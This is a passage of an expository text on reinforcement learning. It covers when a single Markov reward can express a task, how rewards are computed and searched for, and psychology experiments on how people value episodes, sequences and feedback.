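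Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals can't combine pain and hunger in one reward, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. This doesn't follow, because if the state includes how hungry the animal is, one reward can penalise pain heavily at once and hunger only lightly until it becomes severe. Their example of a speaker who may want to persuade someone without losing that person's trust likewise shows that the speaker has two aims, but not that she can't weigh them on one scale.

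The hypothesis of Silver and his co-authors is about how intelligence arises, so the theorems don't refute it either. An agent might become intelligent by maximising one number even if that number can't express every goal. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as learning and imitation. They object to building general intelligence on it partly on safety grounds, since a designer who can't state her priorities correctly may get behaviour she doesn't want.

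### Values without a common scale

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues question whether happiness and justice have a common measure. They use "incommensurable" almost interchangeably with "incomparable" and say that the completeness axiom excludes both. It helps to separate the two ideas. Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit, and options are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

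Options can be comparable even when their values have no common unit. Someone who gives safety strict priority over travel time can rank any two routes, even though no number of minutes saved would make up for an accident. Her preferences satisfy completeness and violate only continuity.

A list of rewards can also represent incomparability if we rank one policy above another only when it is at least as good in every entry and better in at least one. The totals (10, 0) and (0, 10) are then unranked. Improving the first to (11, 0) leaves them unranked, just as a slightly higher salary didn't settle the choice between law and music. Neither a single reward nor Hausner's ranked lists can represent this, because both rank every pair or treat it as a tie. However, this ranking doesn't tell the operator where to send the water, and she still has to choose.

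### What memory can repair

Memory can repair failures of temporal γ-indifference, because a history-based reward can represent any preferences over histories that satisfy the four classical axioms. Memory can't repair a violation of those four axioms unless it changes which outcomes count as the same, as in the reply to Allais. It also can't supply facts about the environment that the agent has never observed.

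| Goal | Is one reward enough with added memory? | What to remember, or what prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worse-off village, by actual totals | Yes | Which village is ahead, and by how much |
| Help the worse-off village, by expected totals | No | Violates independence |
| Put safety strictly first | No | Violates continuity |
| Keep the chance of an accident below a limit | No | Violates independence and continuity |
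| Avoid risk, with a square-root utility | Yes | The total so far |
| Maximise the average of the worst cases | Only to find the best policy | The total so far, and a benchmark chosen in advance |
| Combine rewards that have different discount factors | Yes | The time |
| Stay able to return, in any environment | No | Depends on the environment, not only on the past |
| Leave some options unranked | No | Violates completeness |

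Abel and Ho expect further work on the conditions that other ways of representing goals require, and cite goals based on accumulated reward as an example. Some goals can't be represented even with added memory, and what they need instead varies. Putting safety first requires a second number, limiting risk requires a separate constraint, and keeping the ability to return requires a map.

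## Computer experiments on expressible tasks and designed rewards

Showing that no Markov reward expresses the gate task took a proof, but a designer with another task needs a routine way to find out whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, which numbers to use. Abel and colleagues give a calculation that does both in finite environments, and they used it to estimate how often tasks are expressible. Other researchers have started from the rewards instead, searching thousands for the one that makes a simulated learner do best.

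### From a task to a reward

The calculation is a linear program, a standard method for making one quantity as large as possible while satisfying a list of linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns are the reward for each action in each state and a margin ε. For a set of acceptable policies, it has five steps:

1. List the neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
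2. Calculate the discounted visit counts ρ of every acceptable policy and every neighbour.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value, R·ρ.
4. Require every neighbour's value to be lower than that by at least ε.
5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return these rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward expresses the task.

The rewards also need lower and upper limits, such as 0 and 1, which the published pseudocode omits. Doubling every reward doubles ε, so without limits an expressible task would have no largest ε.

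Suppose Alice accepts only π12, the policy that locks the left gate and opens the right one. Its neighbours are π11 (lock both) and π22 (open both). At γ = 0.9, the requirements reduce to

5.263 [R(left, lock) − R(left, open)] ≥ ε

4.737 [R(right, open) − R(right, lock)] ≥ ε.

Neither bracket can exceed 1, so the largest possible ε is 4.737. The program reaches it with a reward of 1 for locking the left gate or opening the right one, and 0 for the other two actions. π12 then has a value of 10, and its neighbours 5.263 and 4.737. The program doesn't check π21, but that policy's value is 0.

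Now suppose Alice accepts both π12 and π21, so that exactly one gate is open. The neighbours are still π11 and π22. If V is the value that the two acceptable policies share, step 4 requires

V(π11) + ε ≤ V and V(π22) + ε ≤ V.

Adding these gives V(π11) + V(π22) + 2ε ≤ 2V. But 2V is V(π12) + V(π21), which equals V(π11) + V(π22) under every Markov reward, so 2ε ≤ 0. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, reached for example by giving every action the same reward, so the program reports failure.

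### Why the neighbours are enough

With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but a single acceptable policy has only eight neighbours. The program can leave out the other 72 because, as noted earlier, any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal by changing one state's action at a time, without ever lowering its value from any state.

Suppose the program has found rewards under which every acceptable policy beats every neighbour. If we start from an acceptable policy and improve it one state at a time, the first step out of the acceptable set would have to land on a neighbour, which is worse. The improvements therefore stay in the set and end at an optimal policy that is acceptable. Any other optimal policy must be acceptable too. If it weren't, we could switch to it one state at a time without loss, but the switch would pass through a neighbour, which is worse.

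Improving any unacceptable policy eventually produces an acceptable one, so at some point the policy is a neighbour. The original policy is no better than this neighbour, and the neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy, so the original is too.

The program determines whether each task is expressible, but not what the inexpressible tasks have in common. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric condition, in which each policy's visit counts are a point in space. One Markov reward can put all the acceptable policies above some threshold and all the others below it if and only if no weighted average of acceptable points equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones. The gate task fails this condition because the point halfway between π12 and π21 is also halfway between π11 and π22. The earlier task with three gates, which passed the one-change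 test but was inexpressible, fails it too.

This is the looser kind of expression, in which acceptable policies may differ in value. Miura also shows that several rewards, each with its own threshold, can pick out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no unacceptable policy has the same visit counts as an acceptable one. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

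### How hard the calculation is

Abel and colleagues prove that their method runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. (They undercount the neighbours by leaving out the number of states, but the corrected count is still polynomial.) But the input includes the task, which Alice has to write out as a list of policies. "Always move in the same direction" is a list of four policies on a grid of any size, while "Lock at least one of the twenty gates" is a list of 1,048,575. With 20 states and four actions, a complete ranking of policies has about 1.1 trillion entries, which makes the method useless to her even though it is fast relative to the length of the list.

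The method also requires that a reward can be any number. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. A fast method for this problem would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

The proof turns logic puzzles into reward problems. Each puzzle has statements that may be true or false, and conditions such as "at least one of x, y and z is true". The agent makes a single choice between lotteries over final states, with one final state for x and another for "not x". Alice requires an even chance of these two states to be better than a guaranteed reward of 0 and worse than a guaranteed reward of 1. Since every reward must be 0 or 1, exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1, and x is true if that state is the one for x. The condition on x, y and z becomes a requirement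 that an equal chance of their three states be better than a guaranteed 0. Any rewards that meet all of these requirements therefore give a solution to the puzzle.

The problem is hard because Alice can use only two reward levels. If she could also use a reward of 0.5, she could give it to all of these states and satisfy every comparison.

### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If she can list the possibilities, she can combine their requirements in one linear program to find a single reward that works in all of them or determine that none exists. Abel and colleagues prove that there may be none even when the task is expressible in each environment separately. Their proof uses the two environments with swapped actions and assumes that rewards depend only on the state. They suspect that similar cases exist when rewards also depend on the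 action.

Suppose Alice thinks that locking only the left gate and locking only the right gate are equally good, and that locking both is better. If the robot alternates between the gates, the first two options have equal values only if the difference in reward between locking and opening the right gate is 1.111 times the same difference for the left gate.

In a second building, the robot starts at the left gate and then goes to either gate at random after each step. Its visit counts are 5.5 and 4.5, so the ratio has to be 1.222. Only extra rewards of zero satisfy both requirements, and with those rewards, locking both gates is no better than locking one.

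### How many random tasks are expressible?

Abel and colleagues ran their program on random tasks to see whether tasks that no Markov reward can express are common or need careful construction. For each data point, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies and measured the share that some Markov reward can express. The environment usually had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and random transition probabilities that stayed the same across tasks. They varied, one at a time, the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the number of acceptable policies, how unpredictable the transitions were, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

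The share of expressible tasks was below 100 per cent in nearly every case. It was higher under the looser condition than the strict one, and it fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more dissimilar. To control how dissimilar they were, the researchers made altered copies of one random policy, flipping a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace the action there.

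The one-change test explains much of that fall. When only two policies are acceptable, a Markov reward can express the task only if they differ in a single state. If they do, and both policies visit every state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for every other action is enough. We can therefore count the expressible pairs exactly:

| States | Actions | Pairs of policies | Expressible pairs | Share |
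|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 351 | 81 | 23% |
| 4 | 3 | 3,240 | 324 | 10% |
| 5 | 3 | 29,403 | 1,215 | 4% |

Two policies picked at random in a larger environment almost always differ in more than one state, so nearly all such pairs are inexpressible. But people don't pick tasks at random. Someone who would accept either of two policies usually has a reason that connects them, and that reason may make the task easier or harder to express than a random one. The experiment supports the claim that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but we can't infer from it what share of the tasks people want are inexpressible.

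The counts also include tasks that fail only because of a state the agent never reaches, as in the earlier example. Abel and colleagues don't separate these harmless failures from ones like the gates. They also warn that the trends probably depend on their choice of environment and may not hold in general.

### Learning from a designed reward

In their second experiment, they tested whether a learner could use a reward that the program had designed. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it replaces the old estimate with

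(1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ × the highest estimate in the next state],

where r is the reward and the learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The learner took a random action 20 per cent of the time and otherwise the action with the highest estimate.

The environment was the four-by-three grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a wall, a goal and a fire. Each move had a 35 per cent chance of slipping sideways, split equally between the two sides. The task accepted two very cautious policies. In a cell with the fire on its right, an agent that heads up has a 17.5 per cent chance of slipping into the fire. An agent that heads left can't slip into the fire but still has a 17.5 per cent chance of slipping upward, so a cautious agent heads left and waits until it does.

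The ordinary reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. Each of 50 runs had 250 episodes of ten steps. The learner's preferred policy quickly came to match one of the two acceptable policies with the designed reward, but settled slightly short of a match with the ordinary reward.

This result confirms that the designed reward works in practice, but it doesn't show that such rewards are better for learning. The researchers scored the learner by how closely it matched the two policies they had used to build the designed reward, and the ordinary reward favours somewhat different behaviour. They say that neither reward is necessarily better. The designed reward also contained far more information, because someone had to specify two complete policies before the program could produce it.

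### Searching for the reward that raises fitness

In their 2009 simulations, Singh and colleagues chose a measure of fitness rather than specifying policies. They tried thousands of reward functions on Q-learning agents and kept the one that produced the highest average fitness.

In the first simulation, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 cells, divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from one simulated world to the next. Eating relieved hunger for one step and added 1 to fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and an agent that had drunk became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best was:

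| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

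An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, because water would acquire value by leading to food. But Q-learning passes that value back along the route roughly one step at a time, and the agent misses out on food in the meantime. Thirst is bad in every world, and the thirst penalty gives the agent that information immediately. The agent still has to learn where the water is in its own world.

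Rewards that rank policies identically can still lead agents to learn very differently. Agents that received 1 when fed and 0 when hungry did much worse than agents that received a slightly negative reward when hungry. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies if the agent's life never ends. But these agents began with value estimates close to 0, so a small penalty made each action they tried look worse than those they hadn't, which led them to explore.

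The second simulation replaced the food and water with two boxes. An agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Under the best of 54,000 rewards, a hungry agent received −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 in other hungry states. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point.

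### When the best reward differs from the goal

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues extended the search to an agent that couldn't observe everything relevant to its decisions. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors and could detect a worm only in its own cell. After it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its moves with a model based on the false assumption that its observations were a complete state. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently in the same situation.

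| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model kept predicting worms where it had found them before. The best reward combined eating with novelty and gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight. This reward depends on how long ago the bird last took each action, so it isn't Markov on the bird's observations, but it made up for memory that the state lacked.

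Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared designed rewards with better memory. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had already checked ate 0.115 worms per step. With the best reward, the forgetful agent ate 0.075 worms per step, about 65 per cent as many.

They also varied how far ahead an agent could plan when it could see the worm, which was never more than eight steps away. Agents that planned eight or more steps ahead gained nothing from any reward other than the designer's own goal. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead did better with a reward for novelty, which sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. The best reward therefore differs from fitness because of the learner's limits. An agent with enough time, memory and foresight would do at least as well if rewarded for fitness.

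If so, changing the learner should change the best reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested this in a modified version of the hunger and thirst simulation, with episodes of 200 steps. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning agents did with them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

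At γ = 0.99, the best reward in the later work was 0.5 for being fed and −0.05 for being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. The best reward in this version therefore had no thirst penalty, unlike the one found in 2009. This result supports the general explanation that the best reward depends on the learner, but not the particular reward that the first search found.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write rewards for this task. For 53 per cent of them, the best policy under the reward they submitted was wrong in at least one arrangement of the food and water. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy was to stay at the water and collect 0.5 at every step. The trip to the food could take nine steps, and the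 agent had a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again on the way.

Most participants (83 per cent) judged how good each state was by itself and turned that judgement into a number. Only 30 per cent mentioned that the agent would add up the numbers.

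## Experiments on how people value episodes, sequences and feedback

Psychologists and economists have tested whether a person's judgement of a whole episode, or her choice between two schedules, matches the sum of her judgements of the parts. Often it doesn't, but some of the best-known results are compatible with worth being additive and people misremembering it or describing it differently.

### Ninety seconds of cold water

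Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat the sum of the pleasure and pain in an episode as the standard for judging it. By this standard, a course of nine painful daily injections is worse than a course of seven by the pain of two injections. They call a weaker rule temporal monotonicity, which requires that extra moments of misery make an experience worse and extra moments of pleasure make it better. Any sum of rewards obeys this rule if unpleasant moments have negative rewards.

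In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested the rule on 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand, but he then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15 °C. He turned a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14. The order of the trials varied between students. Each student expected a third trial and chose which of the first two to repeat.

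Twenty-two of the 32 participants (69 per cent) chose the long trial. Average discomfort after 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials, at 8.44 and 8.34. During the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 to about 5.7, which was still unpleasant. If discomfort fell steadily, those 30 seconds added about 210 point-seconds to total discomfort.

This comparison needs fewer assumptions than Edgeworth's totals, which require a one-point difference to mean the same everywhere on the scale. The long trial contains all of the short one plus an unpleasant half-minute. A sum must therefore rank the long trial lower, however we rescale the ratings, as long as that half-minute was worse than having no hand in the water.

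The students who felt the most relief were the most likely to choose the long trial. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose it, while the other 11 split almost evenly. Turning a dial might have drawn attention to the ending, so Kahneman and his colleagues repeated the experiment without the dial, and 24 of 37 participants again chose the long trial. Shadmehr (2013) describes a similar result for muscular effort: people preferred producing a force that faded gradually to producing one that ended abruptly, even though they had to produce the fading force for longer.

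### Peak, end or average?

Kahneman and his co-authors explain the choice with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by averaging its worst moment and its last. An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman gave similar evidence. Participants read discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole experience was. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. Peak and end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their judgements, and duration for another 3 per cent.

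| Series | Total | Average | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The table also shows that the peak-end rule isn't needed to explain this result. The plain average falls too, because the extra rating of 4 is below it. The cold-water choice likewise rules out a plain sum but doesn't show which rule people use instead.

Studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, provide some evidence about how people value episodes. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Redelmeier and Kahneman compared patients' reports of pain during the procedure with their later judgements of its total pain. Those judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures, some lasting more than an hour, as especially bad.

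In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then randomly varied how the procedure ended for 682 outpatients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than the rest of the examination. The staff opened the envelope containing each patient's assignment only at the final stage, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

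| | Ordinary ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

Patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant when its ending was extended, as the peak-end rule predicts. But remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with peak pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33), although peak and final pain might do better in combination. Its correlation with duration was only 0.10. If patients had judged procedures by total pain, duration would have mattered much more, since some procedures lasted far longer than others.

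The trial is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people prefer more pain to less, because measured total pain was not higher in the extended group. Average pain multiplied by duration was roughly 99 point-minutes for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the extended one. The extra minutes can only have added to each patient's discomfort, but they added so little that chance differences between the groups hid the increase.

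The effect on behaviour was also uncertain. The trial was mainly meant to compare how many patients came back over about five years, and the difference between 48 and 53 per cent could easily have arisen by chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and abnormal findings. They also didn't know which patients needed to return.

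### Is the memory wrong, or the sum?

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water. On this account, experienced utility is still additive, and people choose badly because they rely on their memory of the pain, which is not additive. Offering the towel would be a good test of this account, but it was only a thought experiment.

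An unpleasant memory can also make an experience worse. Suppose remembering the long trial is one point less unpleasant than remembering the short one. Then 210 seconds of recollection over a lifetime would make up for the extra half-minute, and the long trial would come out better in a sum that included those seconds. Kahneman and his co-authors don't believe the students chose it for this reason, but the possibility makes it harder to say they chose wrongly.

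Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, accept that the students didn't rank the trials by total pain, but deny that this shows neglect of duration. Suppose someone scores a series by adding its total pain to the change between the last two ratings. She scores 2, 5, 8 at 15 + 3 = 18, and 2, 5, 8, 4 at 19 − 4 = 15. She counts every minute in full but still prefers the longer series because she cares strongly about how it ends.

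They also question what people mean when they rate an experience. If a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was, "wonderful" should describe a typical day there. Saying it because you had two weeks of fairly good days would mislead her, since she can decide for herself how long to stay. Someone who rates a medical procedure in the same way leaves out its length on purpose, even if the form asks for "total" discomfort.

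Scalar rewards can also represent a peak-end judgement if the state includes the worst discomfort so far. Each step's reward is minus half of any increase in that figure, and the end of the episode adds a reward of minus half the discomfort at that moment. The series 2, 5, 8, 4 then has rewards of −1, −1.5, −1.5 and 0, followed by −2 for ending at 4, for a total of −6. On the students' dial, the worst discomfort so far has only 15 possible values.

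Without that memory, the peak-end rule violates temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that a common beginning scales all later differences by the same factor. A single 6 is 3 points worse than a single 3, but only 1.5 points worse when both follow an 8, which implies a factor of 0.5. The series 6, 3 is 1.5 points worse than a single 3, but no worse when both follow an 8, which implies a factor of 0.

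The rewards in this construction are Markov, but they don't measure immediate worth. The fourth moment has a discomfort of 4, but its reward is 0 because it doesn't raise the peak. If people value episodes by peak and end, rewards that sum to their judgements can't also describe how each moment feels.

### Dinners, weekends and an unpleasant aunt

People's preferences can also violate additivity when they plan future events, so bad memory isn't the only possible cause. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Eighty-two of them preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, one in one month and the other in two, 57 per cent put the Greek dinner first.

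In a discounted sum, wanting the French dinner sooner means that the first month has more weight than the second, while saving the better dinner for last means the opposite. The two percentages add up to 137, so at least 37 per cent of these students made both choices.

The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so the new question mainly made explicit what was implicit in the old one. This is a more serious problem for reward than dependence on history, because if a person ranks the same two futures differently depending on how they are described, no function of the events can represent her choices, however much memory it has.

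The time between events also mattered. Forty-eight visitors to a Chicago museum scheduled one weekend with an irritating aunt who cooked badly and another with former colleagues they liked.

| Weekends available | Share who put the aunt first |
|---|---|
| This weekend and next weekend | 90% |
| This weekend and 26 weeks from now | 52% |
| 26 and 27 weeks from now | 83% |

When the weekends were far apart, 25 of the 48 visitors still put the aunt first, which doesn't quite support Loewenstein and Prelec's statement that the typical choice reversed. But at least 18 visitors switched, and no constant discount factor γ fits their choices. Saving the better weekend for next week requires a γ above 1, which would give even more weight to a weekend half a year away.

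### Spreading good things out

Additive models also require independence between periods, so if two schedules have the same event on a given weekend, changing that event in both can't change which schedule is better. Another 51 museum visitors chose between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Schedule | Weekend 1 | Weekend 2 | Weekend 3 | Weekend 4 | Weekend 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
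| A | French | Home | Home | Home | Home | 12% |
| B | Home | Home | French | Home | Home | 88% |
| C | French | Home | Home | Home | Lobster | 51% |
| D | Home | Home | French | Home | Lobster | 49% |

The second choice differs from the first only in that a lobster dinner replaces the last dinner at home. In any weighted sum, this change adds the same amount to C and D, so everyone who chose B should have chosen D. At least 39 per cent of the visitors chose B and C instead. With the lobster at the end, an early French dinner spreads the treats more evenly.

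Adding last weekend's dinner to the state was enough for the diner who likes variety, but it isn't enough here, because the dinner before the lobster is at home under both C and D. The two options differ in how long the person has gone without a fancy dinner before the lobster, so the state needs to count the weekends at home since the last fancy dinner. Suppose a fancy dinner is worth 1 when that count is zero, 1.2 after one weekend at home, 1.5 after two and 2 after three. Without discounting, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.5, while C is worth 1 + 2 = 3 and D is worth 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. A Markov reward with this counter in the state therefore produces both popular choices, B over A and C over D.

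Loewenstein and Prelec prefer a model of the schedule as a whole. After each period t, they compare the utility received so far with what the person would have received if the total were spread evenly over the n periods:

dₜ = (t/n) × total utility − utility received so far.

A positive dₜ means that the better part is still to come. The value of a schedule is then

total utility + β Σ dₜ + σ Σ |dₜ|.

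A positive β means a preference for improvement, and a negative σ means a preference for spreading good outcomes evenly. To test for these preferences, they asked 52 museum visitors to rate all 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones. The estimated β was positive for 77 per cent of participants, and σ was negative for 67 per cent. With the weekends labelled 2, 1 and 0 from most to least enjoyable, the best-rated order was 1, 0, 1, 0, 2, which averaged 7.3 out of 10. The steadily improving order 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 averaged 6.1, and the worst-rated order, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, averaged 3.3.

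With the moderate weekend fixed at 1, the new model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the ratings. The correlation for a discounted sum was 0.38 when γ could be above 1 and 0.08 when it couldn't. The new model has a slight advantage in this comparison because it has one more adjustable parameter, for taste, but ordinary discounting still predicted the ratings very poorly.

The model doesn't easily explain the dinner choices that helped motivate it. If the French dinner is worth 1 and the lobster 2, the model predicts a preference for C over D only when −σ is more than 1.67 times β. The average estimates from the weekend ratings were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, so the average participant in that study should prefer D. Individuals differ, and only half of the visitors chose C, but the model doesn't yet explain both results with one typical pair of values for β and σ.

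How long people plan to wait for a pleasant event can depend on whether they are given a time limit. In another study, 101 museum visitors said when they would use two coupons for expensive dinners. The median wait for the second dinner was 8 weeks with no time limit and 26 weeks with a two-year limit. The limit only removes later dates, so it gives someone who simply picks the best dates no reason to wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that the limit changed the period over which people tried to spread the dinners.

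These choices were all hypothetical, and in several of them the researchers told participants to ignore their actual plans. The results show how people think a schedule ought to look. Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether the same people would enjoy the schedule more, or stick to it when the weekend came.

### Impatience and habit

According to Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), the central assumption of the discounted utility model is that one discount rate can represent all of a person's motives for caring about time. The dinner choices cast doubt on that assumption because impatience and the wish to save the best for last favor opposite orders. Choices between single rewards also cast doubt on it, because the discount rate seems to depend on the delay.

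The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) reports that since the 1970s, experimenters have commonly found reversals like the one between 100 and 110, in which people are willing to wait for the larger payment only when both are distant. He reports that animals show these reversals too, and he explains them with hyperbolic discounting. In its usual form, a reward of size A after a delay of D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience.

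Suppose k is 0.25 per month and someone can have 50 at one date or 60 a month later. A year before the earlier date, the 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 60 is worth 60/4.25 = 14.1, so she plans to wait. When the 50 is available immediately, the 60 is worth only 60/1.25 = 48, and she takes the 50. She changes her mind one month before the earlier date. With exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

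Adding the date to the state doesn't solve this problem. A reward that depends on the date can represent either the plan she makes a year ahead or the choice she makes on the day, but not both, because she ranks the same two payments in opposite orders at those two times. Representing both requires a separate reward function for each moment at which she might choose.

The results of such experiments are easy to overstate. As with the 100 and the 110, a person who gives both answers on a single day may still keep to her plan when the time comes. She may also doubt that a delayed payment will arrive, in which case part of her apparent impatience is caution about risk. And she need not consume when she is paid, since she can take the 50 and spend it next year.

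An experiment that Ainslie describes illustrates this last problem. Participants chose between amounts of 1 to 24 cents at delays of 2 to 64 seconds, and their valuations fell hyperbolically with delay. But they received all the money at the end of the session, so the delays didn't affect when they could spend it. The participants seem to have valued the announcement of a win, as players value points in a video game. Ainslie, who advocates hyperbolic discounting, acknowledges that nobody had studied whether people revise their answers after seeing that they are inconsistent.

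Habit formation is another way the past can affect the value of the present. In economic models of habit, people judge what they consume against what they are used to. Suppose the value of a year's spending is the amount spent minus half of the previous year's amount, and a person spent 10 last year. Spending 10, 12 and 14 over the next three years is worth 5 + 7 + 8 = 20. Spending 14, 12 and 10 is worth 9 + 5 + 4 = 18, although the total spending is the same. The reward is Markov once the state includes last year's spending.

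Loewenstein and Prelec explain people's preference for improvement in a similar way. If people adapt to their recent circumstances and dislike losses more than they like equal gains, a rising series feels like a run of gains and a falling one like a run of losses. They cite a study in which most people preferred a rising wage to a flat or falling one for an otherwise identical job.

That preference is only indirect evidence of habit. People might like to look forward to the best years, or might see a falling series of numbers as a series of losses without imagining life on those wages. Someone paid the higher wages first could also save part of them and increase her spending over time, so a taste for rising consumption doesn't by itself require a rising wage.

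### Training a virtual dog

People who reward a learner must decide at each step whether to score the act itself or the act compared with what came before. Designers of learning programs often assume that a trainer's response depends only on the situation and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

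The workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares. An "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each worker which kind of dog she had and showed her examples. After every step the dog took, she gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50, for a mild electric shock, to +50, for praise and treats.

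The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. It behaved as the worker expected on the first two walks, and on the third, every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared feedback on the first step of the third walk, when the dog was in the same place and made the same move in all three groups.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
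| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers therefore tended to reward a step when the dog had been bad and punish the same step when it hadn't. No function of the state, action and next state can give both a reward and a punishment for the same step. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could explain that drop, but it can't easily explain why the feedback would change from reward to punishment.

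MacGlashan and his co-authors propose that feedback resembles the advantage function,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and following the present policy afterwards, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. The advantage is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. If the first step commits the dog to a route, and the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10, the alright route has an advantage of +6 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright one and −4 for a good one.

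This predicts the contrast between bad dogs and the others. It also predicts feedback near zero for an alright dog that behaved as usual, but that dog received the most negative average of the three, though the difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps the workers punished a lack of progress as well as a decline.

The experiment shows that the number on the slider isn't the reward, so a program that adds up those numbers maximises the wrong thing. Markov rewards could still express the workers' goal on the plain state, with a small penalty for each step and a larger one for each green square. The advantage function is itself calculated from such rewards.

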